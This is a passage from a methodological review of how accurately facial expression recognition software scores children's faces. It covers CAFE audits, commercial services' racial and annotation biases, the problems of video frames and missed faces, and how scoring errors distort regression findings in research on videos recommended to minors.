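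CAFE labels each photo with the expression the photographer asked for, but only 40% of viewers saw a neutral expression when a child held a blank face with an open mouth. A model that calls such a child surprised disagrees with the label, but it may have predicted the viewers' answers well, which is what it is trained to do. Some of these errors are therefore harmless if a researcher wants to know how the child looked, but serious if the researcher wants to know whether the child was startled or merely had an open mouth. Human viewers would not have been much help with that second question either.

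### South Asian children

Most other differences in the audit were small. Among the drama students, accuracy was 6 points lower when the student looked away from the camera, and all five models showed this drop. Accuracy was about the same for girls and boys, and across most ages.

The result for South Asian children is harder to interpret. The models were right on 53% of their photographs, compared with 61% for White children and 60% for Black children, and all five models scored below their own average on this group. But the 53% comes from ten children with about eight photographs each, so a gap of 8 points amounts to roughly six photographs per model. Hallmen and colleagues correctly treated each child as one unit in their test and got a p-value of 0.02. They call the finding exploratory. If there were no real differences, ten independent comparisons would have an 18% chance of producing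 at least one p-value that low.

The agreement among the models adds little evidence, because they were all trained on AffectNet and tested on the same few photographs. A few ambiguous poses could have lowered every model's score. LoBue and Thrasher found no significant effect of a child's race on viewers' accuracy, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because they grouped South Asian children with other Asian children.

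South Asian faces may be scarce in the training pictures, as Hallmen and colleagues suggest, but scarcity alone does not fit the rest of their results. Khan and Stinson's *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) sampled 761 pictures from AffectNet and RAF-DB, and only about 4% showed people with the darkest skin. If scarcity were enough to lower accuracy, accuracy should also have been lower for Black children than for White children, but the difference was 0.3 points.

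But equal accuracy does not rule out bias against Black children. A model could correctly label 60% of the photographs in each group, yet tend to mislabel White children as surprised and Black children as angry. The audit's published comparison by race covers accuracy, but the kinds of errors could matter more to a school or a researcher.

### The frozen-features test

A network can fail on children for two different reasons. Its inner layers may produce a description of the face that leaves out what matters, or the description may be good and the head may translate it badly. Hallmen and colleagues separated these possibilities on CAFE with the following procedure:

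1. They froze every layer below the head, so that nothing in those layers could change.
2. They ran the photographs through the frozen layers and stored the resulting descriptions, or features.
3. They split the 154 children into 108 for training and 46 for testing, so that no child appeared in both groups.
4. They trained a new head on the stored features and labels of the 108 children, then compared it with the original head on the other 46.

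The new head was linear, so it could only multiply the numbers in the description by weights and add them up. It could not recover information the description lacked.

Suppose, to simplify, that a description has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the dropped jaw and one for raised eyebrows. The original head scores surprise as 4 × jaw + 2 × eyebrows and gives "neutral" a fixed score of 2. A child resting with an open mouth has a jaw value of 0.8 and an eyebrow value of 0, so surprise scores 3.2 and the head labels the child "surprise". A new head might learn 1 × jaw + 5 × eyebrows instead. Surprise then scores 0.8 for the resting child, and the label is "neutral". A child with both values at 0.8 scores 4.8 under either head and is still labelled "surprise". If the description left out the eyebrows, no choice of weights could distinguish the two children.

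The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of the original head's errors that disappeared:

| Model | Original head | New head | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiEffLib | 64% | 91% | 75% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 48% | 86% | 73% |
| EmoNet | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| DDAMFN++ | 64% | 84% | 57% |
| LibreFace | 59% | 75% | 38% |

The frozen layers evidently hold much more information about children's expressions than the original heads use. The most striking case is OpenFace, which was the worst of the five models with its original head and nearly the best with a new one. The head accounts for well under half of LibreFace's errors but most of the errors in the other four models.

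The new heads also beat the 66% that adult viewers managed, but some of that gain probably comes from learning CAFE's conventions. The adults had no training on CAFE, whereas the heads were trained on labelled photographs of 108 of its children. They could have learned, for example, that the set's open-mouth disgust faces show the tongue, or that the photographer called a blank face with an open mouth neutral. A further experiment supports this explanation. Heads trained on three of the children's sets improved by at most 5 points on the fourth, and two models got worse.

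The test also has no control with adults. Suresh and colleagues' networks also lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar sets of pictures, none of them devoted to children, so a new head trained on posed portraits of adults might bring a similar gain. There is strong evidence that the head is badly fitted, but the idea that adult faces caused the bad fit is plausible and unproven.

### Would commercial services make the same mistakes?

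The confusion between fear and surprise is the main reason to think these results also apply to Face++ or Amazon Rekognition. On CAFE, the five open models labelled 56% of the frightened faces "surprise" on average and got 38% right. Microsoft's service made the same mistake on about two-thirds of the frightened faces in its 2017 test. Microsoft's network and the open models all learned from pictures that people had labelled by eye. If that kind of training causes the mistake, other companies' services probably make it too.

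But the five models agree partly because they trained on the same collection, and they disagree about much else. The share of angry faces misread as disgusted, for example, ranged from none for LibreFace to 63% for OpenFace. A company that trains on its own pictures, perhaps including children, could have a model that makes quite different errors. Companies keep those data secret, and outsiders cannot run the frozen-features test on their services, which return scores without the underlying features.

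The older commercial tests don't settle this question either. Bryant and Howard (2018) used 789 pictures from CAFE that had already passed a cut-off for viewers' agreement. The cut-off removed 45% of the open-mouth faces (not counting surprise) and 28% of the closed-mouth ones, and it left only 27 of the 101 neutral faces with open mouths. The test therefore contained few of the pictures most likely to expose this weakness. Anyone with access to CAFE and to a service could check for it directly by comparing how often the service returns "surprise" for the same child's neutral face with the mouth open and closed.

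The best-controlled test of how age affects commercial services covers only adults. Kim and colleagues used standardised photographs of 171 people in three groups, aged 19 to 31, 39 to 55 and 69 to 80, and ran them through Amazon, Face++, Microsoft and Sighthound in 2019 and again in 2020. All four services were most accurate on the young adults and least accurate on the oldest group, for which none averaged above 68%. Human judges had correctly identified at least 95% of the expressions, and gender did not explain the gap. Age can therefore affect a commercial service's accuracy even when the photographs are standardised. These results are not grounds for expecting the services to be most accurate on children, because children's faces differ from young adults' faces in other ways than old people's do.

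### Anger, contempt and race

Some of the clearest evidence of racial bias in commercial expression scores comes from Rhue (2018), *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, which used Face++ and Microsoft's service to score official portraits of professional basketball players. The players are useful subjects because they are men of similar age and build, in similar clothes, looking at a camera. Rhue's summary for general readers, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* in The Conversation, reports that across 400 portraits Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players on average. Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

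Face++ gave two smiling basketball players similar smile scores, 48.7 for Darren Collison, who is Black, and 48.1 for Gordon Hayward, who is White. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Microsoft's gap in contempt scores appeared for ambiguous expressions and disappeared as the smile widened. Children in ordinary footage often have ambiguous expressions, so the Microsoft pattern would be a problem if it held for them.

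Matching players by smile does not control for the eyebrows, so two men with equal smile scores may differ in the rest of their expression. Human coding of each player's action units would have controlled for these differences. Bias in the software is still the likelier explanation, because it would be odd if Black players systematically lowered their brows for official portraits.

Simple smile detection looks much fairer. In the audit of celebrity photographs described earlier, Raji and colleagues found that the accuracy of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Clarifai's smile detectors differed by less than 1 point between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, though Amazon's was 9 points more accurate for women than for men. They did not test Face++. A service can apparently detect smiles equally well in two groups and still label those smiles with different emotions.

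Khan and Stinson's work on two open models points the same way as Rhue's. They ran the models on FairFace, a large collection of faces that annotators had sorted by apparent race, and took a sample of faces that came out as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. They then looked at what each face was doing. The last column is the remainder, and it is the most that could have been correct:

| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Some other expression |
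|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% | 21% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% | 17% |
| Black | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the faces with a negative label, so these differences do not show that error rates are higher for people who are not White, although Khan and Stinson treat them that way. Suppose that, in every group, software wrongly gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and gives one to 40% of all other faces. Smiling faces would then make up 11% of the negative labels in a group where half the people are smiling, and 23% in a group where 70% are. The table might therefore partly reflect who smiles in FairFace's pictures. Either way, a negative label from these models was very weak evidence of a negative expression, particularly for people who were not White.

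### How people's labels shape the scores

The head learns to translate faces into words from annotators' answers, so it also learns their prejudices. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, offer a precise definition of the problem. Labels are unbiased if, among faces with the same action units, the chance of a given label does not depend on the group a person belongs to. For happiness and gender, this means

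P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

where AU6 raises the cheeks and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Holding the movements fixed matters, because the women in a collection might simply be smiling more.

Chen and Joo used software to detect the movements, after checking that it was about equally accurate for men and women. It was wrong about each movement in 11% to 14% of pictures, so it may have missed some real differences in expression. They found that several large web collections fail the test for gender, especially on happy and angry faces, and that networks trained on them learn the bias. Earlier psychological studies found that people see women as happier than men with equally strong smiles. The collections Chen and Joo examined include AffectNet, on which all five models in Hallmen and colleagues' audit were trained.

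Black children's expressions may be more likely than White children's to be misread as anger. The psychologist Amy Halberstadt, a co-author of the study of children discussing conflicts with their mothers, has examined this possibility with trainee teachers. In a preliminary study that her university, NC State, publicised in 2018, the trainees were more likely to see anger in Black adults' faces than in White adults' faces, and they judged Black children's behaviour as more hostile. The study was small, with 40 participants and 20 faces according to the abstract on NC State's news site. Halberstadt and colleagues followed it in 2022 with *Racialized emotion recognition accuracy and anger bias of children's faces*, which Khan and Stinson cite as evidence that people in schools are more likely to see Black children as angry than White children.

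Other experiments have found otherwise. In *Masking our emotions*, a study of adult faces with and without medical masks, participants wrongly saw anger more often in White actors than in Black ones. This might be because the participants were not trainee teachers, the actors were adults, or the expressions were textbook ones, whereas those in Halberstadt's study were more nuanced. Prejudice probably affects judgments more when an expression is unclear, and annotators of everyday pictures see many unclear expressions.

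Biased labels can hide bias in software. If 100 Black and 100 White children are all asked to make a neutral face, annotators might label 20 of the Black children and 10 of the White children angry. A network that learns to copy the annotators perfectly will do the same. If a tester uses the annotators' labels as the right answers, the network scores 100% for both groups and looks fair. If the tester uses the expression the children were asked to make, the network has wrongly labeled twice as many Black children as White children angry.

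The same labels can also make fair software look biased. Suppose another program judges only facial movements and labels 10 children in each group angry, all of whom the annotators also labeled angry. Scored against the annotators' labels, the program would appear to catch every angry White child but miss half of the angry Black children. Retraining it on those labels to correct the apparent bias would introduce the annotators' bias.

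CAFE partly avoids this problem because its labels record the expression that the photographer requested. Hallmen and colleagues used all 1,192 photographs, so their accuracy figures don't depend on viewers' votes. Bryant and Howard, however, used viewers' votes to decide which photographs to keep in their test. If the viewers tended to see anger in Black children's neutral or sad faces, the cut-off would have removed many of the photographs that a service trained on similar people's labels was most likely to misread in the same way.

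## What changes when the faces come from video?

Expression scores are much less reliable for ordinary video than for photographs. When children acted out emotions in front of a phone, four commercial services recognised up to 82% of the happy faces but at most a third of the sad ones and an eighth of the angry ones. On video of children's spontaneous reactions, five open models did little better than a program that always gives the same answer. Poor picture quality explains some of this, but the larger problem is probably that a typical frame shows a face that is talking, turning away or doing nothing in particular, and the software still returns a full set of scores.

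### How a frame differs from a test photograph

A child in a test photograph usually faces the camera and holds one expression at its peak, while a video frame catches whatever the face was doing at that instant. Speech makes the biggest difference, because a child saying "oh" drops her jaw, and expression software tends to mistake an open mouth for surprise. Heads also turn, hands and toys cover mouths, and movement blurs the picture. *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets* cites a study that collected pictures from the front cameras of 11 phone users for two weeks. The whole face was visible in only 29% of them. Video apps also compress the footage, and some add filters that smooth the skin or enlarge the eyes. Nobody seems to have tested the commercial services on filtered faces of children.

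Most frames show no clear expression, even when children are trying to produce one. In *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (Washington, 2022), nine students labelled 106,001 frames from a phone game in which children act out emotions. Only 39,968 frames received one of seven expression labels, including 16,055 labelled "neutral" and 13,332 labelled happy. Fear appeared in 1,875 frames (1.8% of the total) and anger in 643, which came from 28 children. The team's software chose which frames to show the students first, so the shares in the raw video may differ somewhat.

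A single frame also leaves out movement. Khan and colleagues cite the psychologist John Bassili, who found in the 1970s that people recognise expressions better from moving faces than from still ones. Someone watching the clip can see that the girl's mouth opened because she was speaking, but a service that receives one frame at a time doesn't have that information.

### Four services and a game of charades

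*The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues, 2020) is the main test of commercial services on video of children. It used the same game, *Guess What?*, which a Stanford team developed for autistic children. A parent holds a phone with its screen facing the child, the child acts out the face or emoji shown, and the parent guesses what it is. The phone records the child for 90 seconds.

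The 21 children were 7.3 years old on average, 18 were boys, and all had autism according to their parents. Kalantarian and colleagues took two frames per second from 46 videos, and two people labelled each of the 5,418 frames. The researchers discarded 2,123 frames that at least one rater found unusable, mostly because the image was blurred or the child had left the picture, and another 718 on which the raters disagreed. This left about half of the frames, which were the clearest ones.

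The team ran these 2,602 frames through Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft's service and Sighthound. An answer counted only if it scored above 70 out of 100 or, for Google, was rated "likely" or "very likely". The table gives each service's sensitivity. There were too few frightened faces to test.

| Service | Neutral (1,393 frames) | Happy (864) | Surprised (165) | Disgusted (69) | Sad (60) | Angry (51) |
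|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 49% | 82% | 57% | 6% | 32% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 80% | 48% | 0% | 33% | 6% |
| Sighthound | 65% | 63% | 55% | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Google | no label | 78% | 56% | no label | 17% | 12% |

Over all the frames, Sighthound was right 60% of the time, Microsoft 59% and Amazon 58%. Those figures look respectable until one notices that a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 54%. On the frames that did show an emotion, Amazon was best with 69%, but answering "happy" every time would have scored 71%. (The services had a harder task, since they did not know in advance that these frames weren't neutral.)

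The services that found the most happy faces did worst on neutral ones, which suggests that they labelled too many faces happy. The services also disagreed. For one frame that both raters called neutral, Amazon returned "confused", Sighthound "disgusted" and Microsoft "happy", while Google returned no emotion. Kalantarian and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.74 between the two human raters, lower between every pair of services, and only 0.2 between Google and Sighthound. A researcher who switched between those two services could have reached quite different results from the same video.

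Microsoft's service had recognised 35% to 54% of the angry faces in the four sets of photographs that Howard and colleagues used in 2017, but it recognised only 3 of 51 in these video frames. The requirement of a score above 70 explains part of the difference. The sample is also small, and many of the frames probably show the same child half a second apart. Autism is another possible explanation, because autistic children may express emotions differently from their peers. All the children in the study were autistic, so it cannot separate the effects of autism, age and video.

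### A classifier trained on the game

The Stanford group later used frames from the game to build its own classifier, which it compared with Microsoft's and Amazon's. Of 6,344 frames of 15 children, 757 frames were usable. On a test of 128 frames, the new classifier had the highest F1 score (the combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value described earlier) for neutral, angry, sad and frightened faces. Microsoft's service scored about the same as the new classifier on happy faces (0.82 and 0.81, respectively) and lowest of the three on every other expression.

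This is weak evidence that training on children solves the problem. To get enough examples of the rarer emotions, the group made mirrored, cropped and blurred copies of its frames, apparently before setting aside the 128 test frames. The classifier's training data may therefore have included mirror images of test frames, and almost certainly included the same children, an advantage that Microsoft's and Amazon's services did not have.

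Washington reports a better test, which used the CAFE photographs of young children. A network trained on three public collections, mostly pictures from AffectNet, had an average sensitivity of 52.5% across the seven expressions. The same network reached 64.1% when trained only on the game's frames and 66.9% when trained on all the images. The amount of data can't explain much of the gain, since the public collections contributed over 30,000 pictures and the game about 40,000.

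However, the students who labelled the frames received weekly updates on their performance and competed for a cash prize for the labels that produced the best score on CAFE. This gave them a strong incentive to learn CAFE's conventions. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to train software on frames of children, but CAFE consists of posed photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the network recognizes expressions in video.

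### Children's spontaneous reactions

The newest results come from Hallmen and colleagues, whose audit of five open models also covered two collections of video of children's spontaneous expressions. One was Khan and colleagues' LIRIS-CSE, which has 208 clips, each about five seconds long, of children watching cartoons and film scenes. A typical clip begins with a neutral face, and the expression builds to a peak near the end.

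Each model labelled the frames of a clip separately, and the clip was given the most common label. The models were right on 30% to 42% of the clips, while always answering "happy" would have been right on 34%. The models' scores are slightly inflated because Hallmen and colleagues report each model's results for the part of the clip where it did best. Adult viewers did clearly better, at 55%, though the clips were hard for them too.

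One way to avoid the neutral frames is to label only the peak of the expression. Hallmen and colleagues tried to find the peak automatically by looking for the frame in which the face was most distorted, but this didn't help because faces were most distorted when the children spoke or moved their heads.

Khan and colleagues had earlier reported 75% accuracy on their own clips, using a network they had partly retrained on those clips. They trained on 80% of the frames and checked on 10%, apparently splitting the data by frame rather than by child. At 25 frames per second, almost every frame used for checking would then have had a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The 75% is therefore very weak evidence of how accurate the network would be on children who weren't in the training data.

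Clips in the second collection, EmoReact, can have several labels at once, so Hallmen and colleagues used a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the score required for a label is lowered. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen clip with the emotion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without it. Suppose two happy clips have happiness scores of 70 and 30, and three other clips have scores of 50, 20 and 10. The 70 is higher than all three and the 30 is higher than two, so the happy clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and the AUC is 0.83. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

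The five models' AUCs on EmoReact, averaged over the emotions, ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. An AUC of 0.62 means that the model scored a clip showing an emotion higher than a clip not showing it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Happiness was the only emotion that the models detected appreciably better than chance.

One comparison suggests that video lowers accuracy more than children's faces do. EmoNet, one of the models, also estimates valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an expression looks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its estimates agreed with human ratings at 0.68 on AffectNet's still pictures. Agreement fell to 0.22 on EmoReact's videos of children, but it was just as low, at 0.21, on a collection of everyday video of adults. The two video figures aren't strictly comparable, because the adult video had a rating for each frame and the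 children's video had one for each clip, and they come from a single model.

### Damaged photographs and film stills

Two studies from around 2021, neither of them about children, show that commercial services lose accuracy as image quality drops or expressions become less exaggerated. Yang and colleagues took 838 posed photographs, mostly of adults, degraded them in ways common in phone pictures, and ran the originals and the 21,788 altered versions through five services. For three of those services, the table shows the share of all photographs labelled correctly, followed in brackets by the share in which the service found a face.

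| Change to the photograph | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% (100%) | 82% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Tilted by 45 degrees | 87% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 4% (5%) |
| Lower quarter of the face cut off | 57% (100%) | 61% (100%) | 51% (97%) |
| Lower half cut off | 20% (100%) | 26% (100%) | 0% (0%) |
| Right half cut off | 72% (100%) | 32% (66%) | 0% (0%) |
| Made 75% darker | 31% (95%) | 24% (77%) | 10% (15%) |
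| Heavy blur | 83% (100%) | 75% (100%) | 42% (100%) |
| Heavy noise | 52% (100%) | 70% (99%) | 74% (100%) |

Moderate image damage had little effect on accuracy. Medium blur lowered it by less than five points for Amazon and Microsoft and not at all for Face++. But each service had its own weak spots. Microsoft's often found no face, which leaves a visible gap in the data. Amazon's found a face in nearly every photograph with the lower half of the face missing, but labelled only one in five correctly, when guessing among seven expressions would get one in seven. Those results would look like any others in a researcher's data. Video of children eating, drinking or holding toys to their mouths will contain many frames with the lower face covered.

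Yang and colleagues tested one kind of image damage at a time, but a frame from a dim living room may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Tilting a picture is also a much milder test than turning a head, because the whole face stays visible.

The other study, *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021), used sharp images throughout and compared 1,246 posed laboratory photographs of adults with 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. Among detected faces, accuracy fell from 81% to 57% for Microsoft and from 79% to 32% for Face++. Microsoft's service found no face in 20% of the film stills, so it classified the expression correctly in only about 45% of all of them, while Face++ missed less than 1%.

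Face++ made two errors on the film stills that matter for work with children. Only 20% of its "surprise" labels were correct, which Küntzler and colleagues suggest was because the actors' mouths were open as they spoke. It also mistook every other kind of expression for fear, so only 18% of its "fear" labels were correct. If a study had used that version of Face++ to measure fear in lively footage, most of the faces labelled as fearful would have shown some other expression.

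People also found the film stills harder. Overall, 101 human raters did about as well as Microsoft's service and better than Face++, but they clearly beat both on anger and fear. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, because the coders who assigned them worked from scenes found by searching the subtitles, while the software was given one silent frame.

### Faces that the software never finds

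How many faces the software misses depends greatly on the footage, and children performing for the camera are easier to detect than children who have forgotten about it. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) used video of children playing freely near a small robot that called their names. The software detected no face in 20,170 of the 48,891 frames (41%), so those frames were lost. In *TikTok for good*, Surabhi, Shah and colleagues checked 200 frames from TikTok challenges in which people, 13% of them under 18, pull faces at their own phones. An open-source face detector found all 223 faces in those frames.

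Face detection software may also miss some children more often than others. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) made 75 copies of each of 66,662 pictures, degraded with blur, noise, simulated snow and so on. They counted an error whenever Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's service found a different number of faces in the copy than in the original. In frames from videos of paid adult actors, the error rate was 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light. It was 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people.

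The gap by skin type is small and has been measured only in adults. Errors were least common for the youngest people and most common for the oldest, which is encouraging for research on minors. Still, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* that any bias in face detection carries over into whatever the software estimates next, including emotion. They also found that the commercial detectors generally had gaps as large as those of three academic ones.

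Age estimates are also less accurate on damaged frames. The midpoint of Amazon's estimated age range was off by an average of 5.9 years on the undamaged frames of the actors and 8.3 years on the damaged copies. A researcher who uses estimated age to pick out the children in a video should expect more mistakes in its lowest-quality frames.

### What averaging does

Researchers often hope that errors will cancel out over hundreds of frames, and some errors do. Suppose each frame's score is the correct score for how the face looks plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors in different frames were unrelated, the error in the average of n frames would have a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √n, which is a negligible 0.8 points or so for 600 frames.

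Errors in frames of the same child are not unrelated, because the face, the lamp and the camera stay the same. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

20 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With r at just 0.1, 600 frames give 6.4 points and 10,000 would give 6.3. After the first few dozen frames, more footage of the same child in the same room adds almost nothing.

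Errors with a consistent direction don't shrink as a video gets longer. If a service gives a surprise score of 40 to a talking face and 5 to a silent one, a girl who talks for 60% of a video will average 26, and a boy who talks for 10% of it will average 8.5. She will seem about three times as surprised as he does.

Small errors on neutral faces can distort a child's average score because video contains so many neutral faces. Suppose a child looks frightened in 12 of 600 frames and neutral in the rest. If the service gives each frightened frame a fear score of 60, those frames add 1.2 points to the child's average. If it gives each of the 588 neutral frames a fear score of 3, those add 2.9 points. Most of the child's average fear score would then come from errors on neutral faces.

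Averaging cannot recover undetected faces either, and the service is most likely to miss a child's face at the moments that matter, because frightened children flinch, turn away and cover their eyes. Suppose a girl looks frightened in 100 frames, which would each score 60 for fear, and calm in 500, which would each score 2. Her true average is 11.7. If the service misses half of the frightened frames and 5% of the calm ones, her average drops to 7.5. Another child who behaved in the same way, but in better light or closer to the camera, could still average 11.7.

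## What happens when the scores are used as measures of affect in research?

Errors in expression scores can weaken, hide or invent a finding, depending on the kind of error. Random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Errors that differ between groups, such as children and adults, do more damage because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. These problems are separate from the loose link between a child's face and feelings, so they affect even a study that claims only to describe how faces look.

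### Short videos recommended to minors

Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, studied 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube recommended to test accounts in spring 2023. The 396 accounts posed as 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and struggling 16-year-olds. About 4,310 of the videos were still available when the team downloaded them that October.

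Thirty-two people had already judged whether each video was clearly meant for children, whether it was "problematic" (unsuitable for children under 13, for example because of nudity or violence), and whether it was mentally distressing. Each video's rating is the average of these yes-or-no answers, from 0 to 1.

Xue and colleagues then took frames from each video at equal intervals and ran them through Face++. They averaged the estimated ages and six expression scores (disgust, anger, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) over the frames. They used these averages, along with measures such as brightness and loudness, to predict the human ratings in three linear regressions. Videos meant for children had more faces, and those faces were younger and more fearful. Problematic and distressing videos were darker and had fewer happy expressions.

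Xue and colleagues don't mention checking the Face++ results against human judgements of the same faces, either in the methods and limitations of the first version or in the revised version they published in May 2026. The revised version's appendix contains only separate regression plots for the three platforms. The limitations cover missing videos, captions in other languages, the correlational design and the lack of data on dislikes, but not errors in face analysis.

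Much of the paper doesn't depend on Face++. Using only the human ratings and the platforms' counts, Xue and colleagues found that videos meant for children attracted more views, likes and comments, and that distressing videos attracted fewer views and likes. *#BigTech @Minors* (2025), an article on the audit that produced the videos, reports another finding that doesn't depend on expression scores. Accounts behaving like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those behaving like 16-year-olds.

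Xue and colleagues describe a higher score as a more pronounced expression, but it is mainly a prediction of how viewers would label the face. "Fewer happy facial expressions" means a lower average happiness score, not a lower count of smiling faces. The six average emotion scores add up to about 60, so if Face++ scores total 100, "neutral" accounts for the other 40 or so. Because the regressions leave out neutral, the result for fear means that, among videos with the same estimated age and the same other emotion scores, the more child-directed ones had faces that looked more fearful and less neutral.

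In the table of averages, the figures in the first nine rows also seem to be in a different order from their labels. Brightness, which cannot exceed 255, has a maximum of 258.40, and colour warmth, which is a proportion, has a maximum of 4,772. The rows for age and expressions look plausible, and the error may affect only the table. But if the data were mislabelled in the same way, some of the results for brightness would really be results for sound.

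### One average for everyone on screen

If a 7-year-old girl and her 37-year-old father appear equally often in a video, the average age is 22, the same as for a video of a 22-year-old university student alone. If the girl appears in eight sampled frames and her father in two others, the average is 13. A researcher who sorted videos by average age would put the first video of the family among the adults and the second among the teenagers.

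The average estimated age in Xue and colleagues' videos was 31. A lower average in videos meant for children probably reflects more children on screen, but having fewer old people on screen would also lower it. The average is a poor guide to any particular video.

Averaging also hides whose face is fearful. Suppose the father scores 30 for fear and his daughter scores 0. The video's average age is 22 and its average fear score is 15. Both averages would be the same if the daughter scored 30 and her father 0. "Younger faces with more fearful facial expressions" therefore describes averages for whole videos, and doesn't establish that the young faces were the fearful ones. To find that out, a researcher would have to keep each face's age and expression together and average the children separately from the adults.

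Some averages probably rest on very few faces. The highest average fear score for any video was 99.92, so every face in that average must have scored close to 100. That is unlikely in a video with many sampled faces, so Face++ probably found only one or two. The paper doesn't report the number of frames per video or what happened to videos without a face. The regressions as described give a video with one detected face as much weight as a video with fifty.

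### Random errors

The effect of random errors in the scores depends on whether the scores are the predictor or the outcome in an analysis. Xue and colleagues' regressions use the scores to predict human ratings.

Suppose that each video's measured fear score is the correct score plus a random error. In a regression with no other predictors, the slope comes out on average as

measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

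where V is the variance of the correct scores across videos (the square of their standard deviation) and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the measured slope is half the true one. The errors spread the videos out along the fear scale, so the same change in the rating stretches over a wider range of scores.

The fear scores in Xue and colleagues' videos have a standard deviation of 8.75 points. If half of their variance were error, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, and a real link between fear and the ratings would look half as strong in a simple regression. Because this kind of error weakens the estimated link, a researcher who finds one anyway could reasonably argue that the true link is stronger.

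When the scores are the outcome, random error doesn't shift the estimated slope on average, but it makes the estimate less certain. If a study compares the expression scores of two groups of children, and the error variance equals the variance of the correct scores within each group, the confidence interval becomes about 41% wider. The study would need twice as many children for the same precision. Standardised measures such as Cohen's d would also be smaller, because they divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the scores, which the error increases.

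The reassuring rule about predictors breaks down when a regression has more than one. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, explain that random error can then push a slope away from zero. Suppose that human ratings depend on how young the faces are and not at all on fear, and that young faces get slightly higher fear scores. If the regression measured youth perfectly, it would correctly give fear a slope of zero. If its measure of youth is noisy, the fear score picks up some of the effect of youth. In standardised units, the false slope for fear is

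b × r × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × r²)

where b is the true effect of youth on the rating, r is the correlation between youth and the fear score, and q is the share of the variance in measured youth that is real. With b and r both 0.3 and q at 0.5, the false slope is 0.047. That is tiny, but with 4,310 videos anything above roughly 0.03 would be statistically significant. An average age that mixes children with their parents is exactly the sort of noisy measure that could cause this problem, though nobody has measured its reliability.

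### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose that 5% of children's faces and 5% of adults' faces in a collection of videos show surprise. A service finds 60% of the surprised faces in both groups, but wrongly labels 15% of the other children's faces as surprised and only 5% of the other adults' faces. The share of faces that it labels surprised is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. For children this gives 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 17.3%. For adults it gives 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 7.8%. The study would report that children look surprised more than twice as often as adults, although there is no difference at all.

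With 1,000 independent faces in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6.6 to 12.4 percentage points. With 10,000, it runs from about 8.6 to 10.4, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around the same wrong estimate.

The same error can also hide a real difference. If 20% of the adults' faces showed surprise and the children's rate stayed at 5%, the service would label 16% of the adults and 17.3% of the children as surprised. The groups would look nearly alike even though the adults showed surprise four times as often.

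If the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by s − f. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% for everyone, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5. Equal errors can therefore make a difference look smaller but can't create one. (A service whose false-positive rate exceeded its sensitivity would reverse the difference, but it would be worse than useless.)

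The rates in this example are invented, but a gap of this kind is plausible. In Hallmen and colleagues' audit, the open models wrongly labelled children as surprised much more often when their mouths were open. If the children in a video talk, sing or gape at toys more than the adults do, their false-positive rate for surprise will be higher, even if the software is no more likely to mislabel a child than an adult with the same mouth position.

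TeBlunthuis and colleagues give a real example from text analysis. They used Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity, on 448,000 comments that people had also labelled. The tool was right 92% of the time, but it was slightly more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned race or ethnicity. When they used its labels as the outcome of a regression, they found a small negative link between toxicity and likes that disappeared when they used the human labels. In another regression, with toxicity as a predictor, the tool's errors obscured a link between likes and mentions of identity.

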